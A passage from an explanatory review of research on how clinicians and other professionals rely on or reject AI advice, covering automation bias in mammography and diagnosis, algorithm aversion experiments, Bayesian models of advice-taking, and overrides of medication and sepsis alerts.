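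In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested ten readers from Britain's public breast screening program, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers assessed 60 mammograms without AI, then assessed the same mammograms six weeks later with a commercial AI system that marks suspicious areas. The AI had missed a cancer in 14 of the cases. The readers detected a median of 71 percent of these cancers without the AI but only 39 percent with it.

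Eye tracking suggests why. On the cancers that the AI missed, readers fixed their gaze on points in the image slightly less often than when they read alone (0.44 times per second, compared with 0.47). In *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, Hall (2026) quotes the research team's explanation that people searched less when the AI failed to highlight the right area. The readers' misses are errors of omission, like those in the prescribing experiment.

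The results for false alarms are harder to interpret. Of the 14 cancer-free mammograms that the AI had marked as suspicious, readers correctly cleared 21 percent without the AI and 39 percent with it. So with the AI, readers called fewer cases suspicious both when it missed a cancer and when it raised a false alarm. They may have become more reluctant to call anything suspicious in the second round, which was always the one with AI. But their eye movements changed only when the AI was wrong, which is evidence against a general change of habit. The readers also had little practice with the system, and it was wrong in 28 of the 60 cases because the researchers deliberately included many of its mistakes.

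*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* reports an experiment in which nine readers examined brain scans. Some of the AI's marks were false alarms that pointed to harmless features of the blood vessels, and these misled only the less experienced readers. Inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 both times. An expert can look at a mark and dismiss it, but when the AI marks nothing, the expert has to keep searching an image that the AI seems to have cleared.

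### Accepting advice despite doubts

Wrong advice also does damage when the facts of the case are already written down. In the summer of 2025, Qazi and colleagues ran a randomized trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They gave 44 physicians in Pakistan 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All the physicians had completed 20 hours of training on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. They could use their usual diagnostic resources and, if they wished, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians had access to the original recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

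Graders who did not know which group a physician was in scored the quality of the reasoning. The average score was 84.9 percent with the original recommendations and 73.3 percent with the flawed ones. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. Physicians' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5 percent of cases with the original recommendations and 76.1 percent with the flawed ones.

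The loss was probably larger among physicians who read an error, because the average includes the three cases without planted errors and, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician, only about 70 percent of participants consulted ChatGPT. The training did not fully protect participants, but the trial cannot show whether it helped because everyone had received it. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, found that adding confidence signals to the advice raised scores.

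In a reply to the first trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu objected that any wrong information would have lowered the physicians' scores. The trial cannot rule this out, because no group received the same errors from a colleague or a textbook. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* gives the objection some support. In the programs it examined, a second reader reviews each mammogram after a first opinion. It reports that when the first opinion was wrong, second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the correct decision if that opinion came from an AI instead of a person. The AI's mistakes may have been easier to recognize, though, since it raised more false alarms than human first readers did.

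The trial by Qazi and colleagues is therefore good evidence that wrong advice harms the judgment of even trained physicians, though only weak evidence that they defer to AI in particular. The harm matters to a hospital either way, especially because one faulty model can give the same wrong advice to every doctor who uses it.

Professionals can doubt a model's advice and still follow it. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) had 59 nurses and 9 physicians each review 21 short cases that included a language model's diagnosis and recommendation. Eleven of the recommendations were deliberately wrong. Participants accepted or rejected each recommendation, rated their trust in it on a seven-point scale, and then learned whether it was right.

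Participants trusted the wrong recommendations 0.77 points less on average, but still accepted half of them (374 of 748). They rejected 16.5 percent of the right ones, counting 50 missing responses as rejections. Without those responses, they rejected 13 percent of the right recommendations and accepted 52 percent of the wrong ones.

Overall, participants made the right choice 66 percent of the time. Accepting every recommendation would have been right 48 percent of the time, so they could tell good advice from bad to some extent. But they doubted the wrong advice only mildly. For a typical nurse with an easier case, trust fell from about 4.8 for a right recommendation to about 4.0, the middle of the scale, for a wrong one. Someone who half trusts a recommendation still has to accept or reject it, and accepting is easier than working out an alternative.

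Feedback did not obviously make participants more careful. After four correct recommendations, they saw their first wrong one, and 28 of the 68 (41 percent) accepted it. Over the whole session, they accepted wrong recommendations at a higher rate, even though they had learned along the way that the AI was often wrong. The cases differed, so some later errors may have been more convincing.

Choudhury and colleagues caution that these averages do not show that anyone recognized an error and accepted it anyway. The sample was small, nobody verified the participants' credentials, and diagnosing from a short written case is not a nurse's usual job.

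### How contradiction moves a confident person

Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, found that contradictory AI advice changed people's estimates most when they had been most confident. The 377 participants were members of the American public, not professionals. Each looked at 160 photographs of faces and estimated the probability that the person was over 21. They could then revise each estimate after seeing an AI recommendation, either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21".

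Participants left their estimate unchanged 79 percent of the time. When they were nearly certain, they moved by less than one point on average if the AI agreed and by 20 to 29 points if it disagreed. Participants who leaned only slightly away from the AI's answer moved by about 8 points.

The odds rule predicts the reverse. The AI recommended "over 21" for 82.5 percent of people over 21 and for 30 percent of those who were not, which gives that recommendation a likelihood ratio of 2.75. The ratio for "under 21" is 4. The last column of the table shows the participants' first estimates updated by these ratios, assuming the AI's evidence was independent of theirs.

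| First estimate that the person is over 21 | AI recommendation | Average revised estimate | Odds rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | Over 21 | 32% | 7% |
| About 45% | Over 21 | About 53% | About 69% |
| 97.6% | Under 21 | 78% | 91% |

Multiplying the odds by a fixed ratio changes a probability most near the middle and very little near 0 or 100 percent, but participants changed their estimates most near the extremes. Going from 2.5 to 32 percent would take a likelihood ratio of about 18, far more than this AI's recommendations justified.

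The independence assumption matters because the participants and the AI were looking at the same photographs. Kovach and colleagues point out that without this assumption, Bayes' theorem can fit almost any change, since the right ratio could differ from photograph to photograph. Even then, the theorem cannot explain why someone who starts at exactly 0 percent would move, because zero odds multiplied by anything are still zero. The researchers also tried a standard version of the theorem that accounts for people giving too much or too little weight to the advice and to their own first estimates. It captured 42 percent of the variation that any rule could have predicted.

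A much simpler rule captured 91 percent. It assumes that people treat "more likely over 21" as a claim that the probability is at least 50 percent. If their estimate already fits the claim, they leave it alone. If it does not, they move part of the way to 50 percent:

new estimate = w × first estimate + (1 − w) × 50%

With the best value of w, 0.44, the rule moves someone from 2.5 percent to about 29 percent, close to the 32 percent Kovach and colleagues observed. The further someone starts from 50 percent, the further the rule moves them. This is an understandable way to respond to an opaque model, because a person can understand the model's conclusion without knowing how strong its evidence is. However, the rule describes the average better than it describes individuals. A version of Bayes' theorem fitted about a third of participants better than a more flexible form of the rule did.

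Such large changes may be justified. Participants' first estimates were on the correct side of 50 percent only 62 percent of the time, so many who reported near certainty were probably overconfident and had good reason to back down. Kovach and colleagues allowed for this by letting the Bayesian version treat extreme estimates as less than certain, and it still fitted worse. After the advice, participants were right 66 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for the AI alone, so they would have done better overall to follow it more often. But they responded in much the same way whether the AI was right or wrong, and telling half of them its accuracy made little difference.

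Feeling certain may therefore protect a professional less than she expects. If a doctor's estimate rose from 2.5 to 32 percent, it would cross a 10 percent threshold for treatment. Under the odds rule it would have risen only to 7 percent, so she should not treat. It is less clear whether doctors respond this way. Kovach and colleagues re-analyzed data on radiologists who received AI predictions and found a similar pattern when the AI's prediction was fairly certain, but they call this evidence only suggestive.

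### What the call screeners could see

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied people making real decisions with faulty scores. At a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a risk score from 1 to 20, based on how likely the children were to be placed outside the home or reported again. If the score for placement was 18 or higher, the software labeled the case a "mandatory" investigation, and a screener needed a supervisor's approval to turn it down. A software fault caused some inputs to appear as zero, so some scores were wrong. The researchers compared the scores on the screen with those the software should have shown.

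Screeners investigated 66 percent of the cases labeled mandatory, but only 57 percent of those that should not have had the label. They did better when the score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those whose correct score was higher, and around 30 percent of the rest. These extra investigations were often worthwhile, since social workers provided services in more than half of the investigated cases whose score was too low, compared with 15 percent of the other investigated cases.

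The screeners paid attention to the tool. After it was introduced, they investigated 71 percent of the highest-risk cases, up from 58 percent, while their overall investigation rate stayed at about 45 percent. But among cases that should have had the mandatory label, they investigated about the same share regardless of the score shown, even when the placement score was more than 12 points too low.

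Screeners may not have noticed the errors. The correct scores came from county records that they could read themselves, so someone who judged each case from the call and the records would agree with the correct score more often than with the faulty one, even without suspecting a fault. Screeners still investigated more than half of the cases that the software had wrongly labeled mandatory, although some of those families may have needed a visit for other reasons.

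Either way, the screeners had evidence that did not depend on the score. Whatever the score, they heard the caller's allegation without having to look for it, and the fault had not altered the records. By contrast, a radiologist has to search for a cancer that the AI has missed, and the physicians in the experiments by Vinas and colleagues could learn about the drug only from the patients they chose to treat or leave untreated.

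Independent evidence cannot be the whole explanation, because the physicians who read the errors planted in ChatGPT's answers also had the facts of each case and their usual resources. One difference is that ChatGPT gave them a complete diagnosis, which they could adopt without doing the reasoning themselves. A risk score does not describe what is happening in a family, so the screener still has to think about the call. The hotline decisions also affected real children, while the cases in the trial were fictitious.

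De-Arteaga and colleagues could not test which of these conditions mattered, because they were analyzing past decisions. They suggest that showing screeners the inputs behind each score might have exposed the fault, but might also have discouraged them from checking the original records. They also think it was important that screeners had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. It is unclear whether people hired afterward would resist a faulty score as well.

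## Why professionals reject a model that is right

People often reject a correct model because they have seen it make mistakes or because they overrate their own judgment. Most of the evidence comes from students and online workers. The most detailed experiment on professionals found that radiologists gave an accurate AI too little weight overall, but it misled them on some X-rays.

### What seeing a mistake does

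Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, ran five experiments in which people chose between a statistical model and a human forecaster. In the first, 361 participants used application files to predict business students' percentile rank in their class. The model used the same data, so participants had no information it lacked. Before choosing, some participants made 15 practice forecasts, some saw 15 of the model's forecasts, some did both and some did neither. Those who practiced or saw the model's forecasts also learned the students' true results. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own forecasts or the model's on ten more students, earning $1 for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth.

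Participants who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even when they had seen it outperform them. In other experiments, participants ranked American states by their number of airline passengers. The human forecasts had almost twice the model's error, yet seeing the model perform still made participants less likely to choose it. Seeing a human forecaster's mistakes did not significantly reduce their willingness to choose the human.

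The participants' beliefs about accuracy make this harder to explain. The table shows how often participants in the first experiment thought each source would come within 5 percentiles. The last row is based on the bonuses each source would have earned.

| What participants had seen | Model's forecasts | Own forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 47% | 37% |
| Own forecasts only | 48% | 27% |
| Model's forecasts only | 28% | 33% |
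| Both | 37% | 32% |
| *Actual accuracy* | *18%* | *14%* |

Participants who saw the model's forecasts were right to think less of it, because everyone had expected far too much. But those who saw only the model's forecasts wrongly concluded that they would do better themselves. Those who saw both the model's and the human's forecasts still rated the model about 5 points higher, close to the true gap of 4. Yet across the experiments, people who had seen the model perform mostly bet on the human. Even people who were equally confident in the model and the human usually did so.

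Participants in these experiments had to commit to one source for all their forecasts before seeing the cases, whereas a doctor can accept a model's output for one patient and reject it for the next.

People sometimes underreact to a machine's errors. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants changed their beliefs about an AI's accuracy in the right direction after its successes and failures, but only about half as much as Bayes' theorem required. *Learning to Trust* (2026) estimated how strongly single outcomes shifted people's trust in an AI that reported its own confidence. When the AI was overconfident, wrong answers shifted general trust more than right ones did (learning rates of 0.46 and 0.29). When it was underconfident, right answers shifted it much more (0.51, against 0.14 for wrong ones). People seem to learn most from the more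 surprising outcome, so a confident mistake is likely to be especially damaging to trust.

### When people prefer an algorithm

People who have not seen an algorithm fail often prefer its advice to another person's. In *Algorithm appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, gave them all the same advice (163 pounds) and let them revise their guess. On average, people moved 45% of the way from their first guess to the advice when told it came from an algorithm, and 30% when told it came from other people. The same preference appeared when people predicted the ranking of songs (37% against 21%) and romantic attraction (38% against 26%).

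This is consistent with the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, in which participants who had not seen the model perform were also fairly willing to use it. But in a further experiment by Logg and colleagues, participants still relied on an algorithm too little. They were told that its advice drew on estimates from 314 people, so they should have abandoned their own guess and adopted the advice, but they gave it a weight of only 0.34. Advice from one random person received a weight of 0.24.

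Logg and colleagues compared 301 online workers with 70 people who worked in national security, mostly for the US government. The professionals were less receptive, giving little weight to advice from either an algorithm or other people. When the advice came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than the online workers'. However, the accuracy comparison covers only three events, and the advice for one of them was badly wrong, giving a 12 percent chance to an event that happened.

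The 2025 meta-analysis *AI aversion or appreciation?* combined 442 results from 163 studies with about 82,000 participants. People preferred AI to humans by an average of 0.27 standard deviations when they thought that the AI was more capable and that the decision did not need to be tailored to the individual. When either condition was missing, they preferred humans by 0.50 standard deviations. This suggests that doctors and judges will often resist even a model they consider capable, because they believe each patient or defendant needs individual attention.

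People's stated preference for AI was stronger than the preference they showed in their behavior, so surveys may overstate how much people will use a model. Stated doubts can also be misleading. The nurses and physicians studied by Choudhury and colleagues reported less trust in wrong recommendations but still accepted half of them. A hospital has to look at its staff's decisions to find out how they use a model.

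### The chest X-ray experiment

The radiologists mentioned earlier, who gave an AI too little weight, took part in an experiment reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026). The 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients at Stanford. They estimated the probability of various abnormalities and recommended whether to treat or follow up. They always had the X-ray, and sometimes also had the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI used only the X-ray.

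Most of the radiologists (159) read different patients under each of these four conditions. Another 33 read the same 60 patients under all four, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient. The remaining 35 read 50 patients without the AI and then again with it. In these last two groups, the researchers could see how each radiologist's opinion of the same patient changed.

Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues used the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists as the correct answer. "Accuracy" here therefore means agreement with that panel. The AI was CheXpert, an academic model trained on about 224,000 X-rays. It dates from 2019, which is old by current standards. Radiologists would lose more accuracy by underusing a better model, though they might also weigh its predictions differently.

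The main analysis covered two broad findings: cloudy areas in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart and central chest. The AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists on these findings. The radiologists did not ignore its output, since seeing it reduced the average gap between their estimates and the AI's by 18 percent, but their average accuracy did not significantly improve. Clinical history, which the AI lacked, reduced their average error by 4 percent.

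To find out why the AI had not helped, the researchers compared the radiologists with a perfect reasoner who had the same evidence. For this Bayesian benchmark, they used a statistical model to estimate how likely the panel was to find an abnormality, given both the AI's estimates and the radiologist's own unaided ones. They then looked for the formula that best described what the radiologists had actually done. Written in terms of odds, it was approximately

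new odds = (own odds)^0.88 × (AI's likelihood ratio)^0.26

Both exponents would be 1 for a perfect reasoner. The radiologists gave their own opinion almost full weight but heavily discounted the AI's evidence. They also treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray, an error called correlation neglect.

Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of an abnormality at 20 percent, and the AI's output has a likelihood ratio of 8 when considered alone. According to the formula, she will raise her estimate to about 34 percent. That is much too low if the AI's evidence is entirely new to her, because the correct estimate is then 67 percent. If the AI has only detected a shadow she has already taken into account, she should have stayed at 20 percent. Her 34 percent is right only if the AI's evidence has a likelihood ratio of about 2 given the evidence she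 has already used.

The two mistakes partly offset each other, but on different X-rays. In about a quarter of the readings, the AI's new evidence was at least as strong as it looked, and radiologists made clearly smaller errors when they saw it. In another 22 percent, the AI's output pointed one way on its own but the opposite way given what the radiologists already knew, and seeing it made them less accurate. In the rest, the AI's evidence was weaker than it looked, and seeing it made them slightly less accurate on average. The gains and losses roughly canceled out.

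Radiologists benefited most when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent, and did worse when it was unsure. When it gave a probability between 20 and 60 percent, they tended to raise their own estimates, although a perfect reasoner would have lowered them on average. Discounting the AI cannot explain this, because someone who gives good evidence too little weight still moves in the right direction. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, it is usually better to assign an X-ray to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone than to a radiologist who can see the AI's output.

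The experiment used past patients' cases, and the results might change with training or long experience. But the participants were about as accurate as the radiologists who originally read the same X-rays, and paying them for accuracy made no significant difference.

### Distrust of the model or confidence in oneself

One proposed reason people reject good advice from a model is that they want control. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) found that people are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. Their changes may make the forecasts a little worse, but the result can still be better than if they had rejected the algorithm. But a wish for control cannot be the whole explanation. In one of the 2015 experiments, participants had no control either way, because they chose between the model's forecasts and a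 stranger's. Seeing the model's mistakes still made them less likely to choose it.

People may also believe that a formula cannot account for what is particular to an individual case. Participants in the 2015 experiments thought that humans were better than the model at treating each student individually, but not each state. Yet in both tasks, seeing the model make mistakes made them less willing to use it. The belief may therefore add to people's resistance, especially in medicine, but people can resist a model without it.

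On average, radiologists lowered their estimates when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent. This is evidence against the idea that liability makes them so reluctant to rule out a disease that they only raise their estimates after seeing the AI's output. Agarwal and colleagues tested a rule of this kind, and it fitted worse than their formula.

The remaining explanations are distrust of the model and overconfidence in one's own evidence. They are easy to confuse because both lead a person to give the model too little weight, but several experiments measured them separately.

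Distrust of the model best explains why people use it less after seeing it fail. In the first experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, average confidence in the model was 3.0 on a five-point scale among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.5 among those who had seen only the model's. The two groups hardly differed in their confidence in themselves (2.7 and 2.6). A statistical analysis found that lower confidence in the model accounted for part of the drop in its use, but found no such role for confidence in the human forecaster.

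Overconfidence can lead people to use a model less even when they trust it as much as before. In another of these experiments, some participants earned money for any forecast within 20 percentiles of the truth instead of 5. This easier target raised their confidence in their own forecasts but not in the model's, and they chose the model less often. Similarly, in Logg and colleagues' airline task, 88 percent of people chose the algorithm over another participant's estimate, but only 66 percent chose it over their own, although confidence in the algorithm was practically the same in both groups. Distrust of algorithms would not explain why the national security professionals also discounted advice from people.

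The evidence on radiologists is less clear. Only 16 percent of those in the X-ray experiment thought the AI was inaccurate, so open distrust was uncommon. But a radiologist can consider an AI accurate and still underestimate its accuracy. In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Martin (2026) re-analyzed the data using all 15 findings for which the AI gave predictions, and compared each radiologist's average confidence with their accuracy when working without the AI. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those with a smaller gap between confidence and accuracy gained more from the AI. A gap one standard deviation smaller went with an extra improvement of about 0.5 percentage points, nearly as large as the average improvement of 0.52 points.

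This is weak evidence for overconfidence because the gap also counts radiologists who were less confident than they should have been. When Martin used a measure that separates overconfidence from underconfidence, more overconfident radiologists gained less, but the result was not statistically significant. Agarwal and colleagues also found that their main results held after they corrected each radiologist's probabilities for miscalibration. Better evidence comes from a later fact-checking experiment, in which Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky traced people's weak response to AI mainly to overconfidence in their own judgment.

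The right remedy depends on why a professional rejects the model. Evidence of the model's accuracy may help someone who distrusts it after a mistake, but someone who overrates her own judgment needs to see how often she is wrong. *Interaction Context is Key* (Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe, 2025) combined 32 experiments on ways to reduce algorithm aversion and found a modest average effect of 0.23 standard deviations. Changes to the setting in which people use the algorithm worked best, at 0.55. The researchers suggest, for example, telling users how many other people found the algorithm useful. But this doesn't help a professional recognize a wrong output, so it could also increase automation bias.

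### How one person can make both mistakes

A radiologist can trust an AI too little on one X-ray and too much on the next without changing her attitude toward it. This happens if she applies the same discount to evidence that is new to her and evidence she has already counted. Naive advice weighting has a similar effect because it ignores how strong a person's private information is.

The difficulty of the case also matters. An easy case can make people more confident in themselves and less interested in the model, as the easier forecasting target did. But people may also doubt the model's advice when a case is hard. Participants in the study by Choudhury and colleagues trusted the AI's recommendations about half a point less, on a seven-point scale, when they considered a case harder to diagnose.

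Confidence does not reliably protect people from bad advice. In the X-ray experiment, the AI made radiologists less accurate in cases where, without it, they were confident that an abnormality was absent. Similarly, Kovach and colleagues found that people who were nearly certain changed their estimates most when an AI contradicted them.

The order in which people receive information may explain some of the differences between studies. Logg and colleagues asked people for an estimate before giving them advice, and people then moved their estimates less than halfway toward the advice. In the earlier experiment on mammograms, radiologists received a suggestion with every image and often followed it when it was wrong. People may defend an answer they have already given, and they may stop looking for other evidence if they see the output first. But these studies also differed in their tasks and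 participants, so comparing them is not a fair test of order.

Professionals can also come to reject a model much less often as they gain experience with it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) studied nearly 400 radiologists in a hospital system that introduced an AI to detect blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30 percent of the AI's flags in the first year and 12 percent by the second. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped checking its work as carefully. The rejection rate does not distinguish between these explanations, because it does not show which of the rejected flags were correct.

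Even after five years, however, some radiologists still rejected about half of the AI's positive findings, while others accepted nearly all of them. How often they agreed with the AI was not clearly related to their years of experience. A radiologist who rejects many findings may be averse to the AI, or may be better than her colleagues at spotting its false alarms.

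## What happens when clinicians override deployed systems

Clinicians override most medication alerts from hospital software. Many of these overrides are right. When a condition is rare, most alerts about it will be false even if the software is fairly accurate. But clinicians also dismiss some true alerts, and an override rate alone does not show how many.

### Medication alerts

Much of the evidence comes from prescribing software, which warns doctors about problems such as allergies or dangerous drug combinations. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies in which clinicians overrode between 46.2 and 96.2 percent of alerts. Most of these alerts follow simple rules, so doctors can usually tell what triggered them. They are less opaque than a risk score, but they show how clinicians respond to frequent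 interruptions from software.

In most of the studies, pharmacists or physicians also judged whether the overrides were appropriate, using the patient's chart and published guidelines.

| Type of alert | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 63.4–100% |
| Dose | 43.9–88.8% |
| Kidney function | 27–87.5% |
| Older patients | 14.3–57% |
| Drug interaction | 0–95% |

Differences between doctors alone can't explain how wide the range for drug interactions is. Reviewers within a study usually agreed, but each research team wrote its own criteria, and the software also differed across studies.

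The reasons that doctors gave are more informative. A common reason for overriding an allergy alert was that the patient had taken the drug before without a reaction. If the software did not use that history, the doctor had nearly decisive evidence that it lacked. For drug interaction alerts, doctors often wrote that they would monitor the patient. That plan is not evidence against the alert, because it accepts that the risk exists, and the safety of the override then depends on how well the patient is monitored.

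*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 24,849 drug interaction alerts in primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. Clinicians accepted 40 percent of them. Reviewers checked 496 overrides by the 62 clinicians who overrode most often and judged 68.2 percent appropriate. The other 158 exposed patients to risks such as a sharp drop in blood pressure or damage to the heart. Clinicians who override less often may choose their overrides better, so their rate of appropriate overrides may be higher.

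Inappropriate overrides seem to harm people. Poly and colleagues report that inappropriate overrides in intensive care were associated with about six times the odds of an adverse drug event. But hospitals often can't tell which overrides were inappropriate. Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, counted 4.4 million alerts in Saudi Arabia. Clinicians overrode 95 percent of them, and in 37.7 percent of cases they recorded no reason.

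### Why most alerts about a rare condition are false

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, affects only a few percent of hospital patients. The FDA (2026), which regulates medical devices in the United States, published results from a test of one sepsis alert on 7,732 hospital stays. Physicians reviewed every stay with possible signs of sepsis to decide which patients had it.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
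|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 185 | 784 | 969 |
| Not flagged | 48 | 6,715 | 6,763 |
| Total | 233 | 7,499 | 7,732 |

The software flagged 79 percent of the patients with sepsis around the time the sepsis began, and 10 percent of the patients without it. But only 185 of the 969 flagged patients, or 19 percent, had sepsis. There were 32 patients without sepsis for every patient with it, so the 10 percent flagged wrongly far outnumbered the 79 percent flagged correctly.

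The odds rule gives the same answer. The starting odds of sepsis are about 1 to 32, and multiplying them by the flag's likelihood ratio of 7.6 gives 7.6 to 32. If 30 percent of patients had sepsis, an equally accurate flag would be right 77 percent of the time. At the actual rate, false flags would have to fall from 784 to 185 for half of all flags to be right without more missed cases.

The measured accuracy also depends on whether people count patients or individual alerts, because the same patient can set off several alerts and an alert can come at the wrong time. In the FDA's figures, 11.7 percent of the 1,895 separate flags were correct. For a system made by Epic, a large supplier of hospital records software, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* found that 14.5 percent of flagged stays involved sepsis but only about 4 percent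 of individual alerts were correct, or roughly 24 false alerts for each true one.

This arithmetic makes override audits hard to interpret. A doctor who dismissed all 969 flagged patients without looking at any of them would be right 81 percent of the time, but would miss all 185 patients the system had correctly flagged. An auditor who found 81 percent of her overrides appropriate might wrongly conclude that she had assessed the patients carefully.

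A 19 percent chance of sepsis may not justify treatment, but it easily justifies an examination, which takes little effort. Suppose the doctor looks for the sign from the earlier example, which has a likelihood ratio of 8, and the software did not use that sign or anything related to it. If she finds the sign, the chance of sepsis rises to 65 percent. If she doesn't, it falls to 5 percent, and she can reasonably override the alert, but not before she has examined the patient.

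### How false alarms lower attention

Frequent false alarms can lead clinicians to stop checking alerts. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how overriding becomes a habit, so that clinicians miss true alerts as well. A review, *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, cites research by Ancker and colleagues in which clinicians paid less attention to each alert when a patient's visit produced more of them.

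The same review describes an academic medical center where clinicians received an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92 percent of them clinically insignificant. The hospital withdrew the system and redesigned it to give 75 percent fewer alerts, and clinicians accepted a larger share of them. This increase does not necessarily mean that clinicians paid more attention. If the redesign removed only insignificant alerts, about 4 of the remaining 12 would be significant, compared with 4 of 48 before. A doctor who accepted only those four before and after the redesign would go from accepting 8 percent of alerts to 33 percent.

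Better evidence requires tracking how clinicians respond to correct alerts. TREWS, a machine-learning system for detecting sepsis, ran in five Johns Hopkins hospitals from 2018 to 2020. When it raised an alert, a clinician could open it and record whether the patient had sepsis. When patients did have sepsis, clinicians were less likely to respond within three hours if there had been many alerts in the previous 24 hours. Slow responses were not clearly associated with a high number of admissions, so general busyness probably does not explain the whole pattern. However, nobody varied the number of alerts experimentally, so other factors could still explain the slower responses.

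### Two sepsis systems

In 2018, Epic released its first sepsis model, a proprietary system that hundreds of American hospitals adopted. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* cites an external validation on 38,455 hospitalizations, in which the model detected only 33 percent of sepsis cases, and only 12 percent of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Its AUROC was 0.63, meaning that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis would get a higher score than one without it 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

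*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the model may have done badly partly because it used antibiotics as a predictor. Doctors usually order antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so the doctor's own suspicion could raise the score. A doctor who took such an alert as confirmation would be counting her own opinion twice, which is an extreme form of information overlap. According to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (Mirugwe, 2026), the model's reported success at identifying high-risk patients dropped from 87 percent to 53 percent when researchers used only data from before anyone ordered a blood culture.

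*Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that TREWS, which did not use antibiotics as an input, detected 82 percent of sepsis cases among 469,419 patient encounters. Clinicians recorded a judgment on 89 percent of its 31,591 alerts, and in 38 percent of those judgments they agreed that the patient had sepsis.

Clinicians overrode most of the alerts they evaluated. Researchers later used patient records to identify who had sepsis, which makes it possible to estimate how often the overrides were correct.

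| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician confirmed the alert | about 5,400 | about 5,300 |
| Clinician dismissed the alert | about 2,200 | about 15,400 |

About 87 percent of the dismissals were right, compared with 73 percent if clinicians had dismissed every alert, so they could tell true alerts from false ones to some extent. But they dismissed 29 percent of the alerts for patients who had sepsis, and about half of the alerts they confirmed were for patients who did not have it. The records are an imperfect standard, and some patients may have developed sepsis only after the clinician saw them.

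Clinicians were more likely to dismiss a true alert during evening and night shifts, and also when the patient lacked typical symptoms of sepsis. The absence of these symptoms is evidence against an alert, and the alert is usually false. But a warning system is most useful before the symptoms appear, when bedside evidence is most likely to mislead.

### Did following the alerts save lives?

The best-known result about TREWS concerns 6,877 patients with sepsis. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* reports that, after statistical adjustment, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when no one did (95 percent confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1), a relative reduction of 18.7 percent.

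Prompt treatment could well explain this. Patients whose alerts clinicians confirmed promptly also received their first antibiotic order almost two hours sooner. But clinicians chose which alerts to confirm based partly on how the patient looked. They were more likely to dismiss a true alert if the patient was severely ill in other ways, and such patients are more likely to die regardless of how clinicians respond to the alert. A doctor who already suspected sepsis would also confirm and treat quickly, and might have treated just as quickly without the alert.

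A made-up example shows how large this selection effect can be. Suppose 1,000 patients with sepsis trigger alerts, and promptly confirming an alert has no effect on survival. Half the patients are easy to recognize, and 10 percent of them die. The other half are harder to recognize, and 20 percent of them die. Clinicians promptly confirm 80 percent of the alerts in the first half and 40 percent in the second. Then 80 of the 600 patients with promptly confirmed alerts die (13.3 percent), compared with 70 of the other 400 (17.5 percent). Prompt confirmation appears to lower mortality by 4.2 percentage points, although it has no effect.

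Adjustment removes this kind of difference if the records capture whatever made a patient hard to recognize, but they don't capture everything a doctor sees at the bedside. The bias could also run the other way, if clinicians responded fastest to the patients who looked most ill. The TREWS comparison is therefore consistent with a real benefit but can't establish one.

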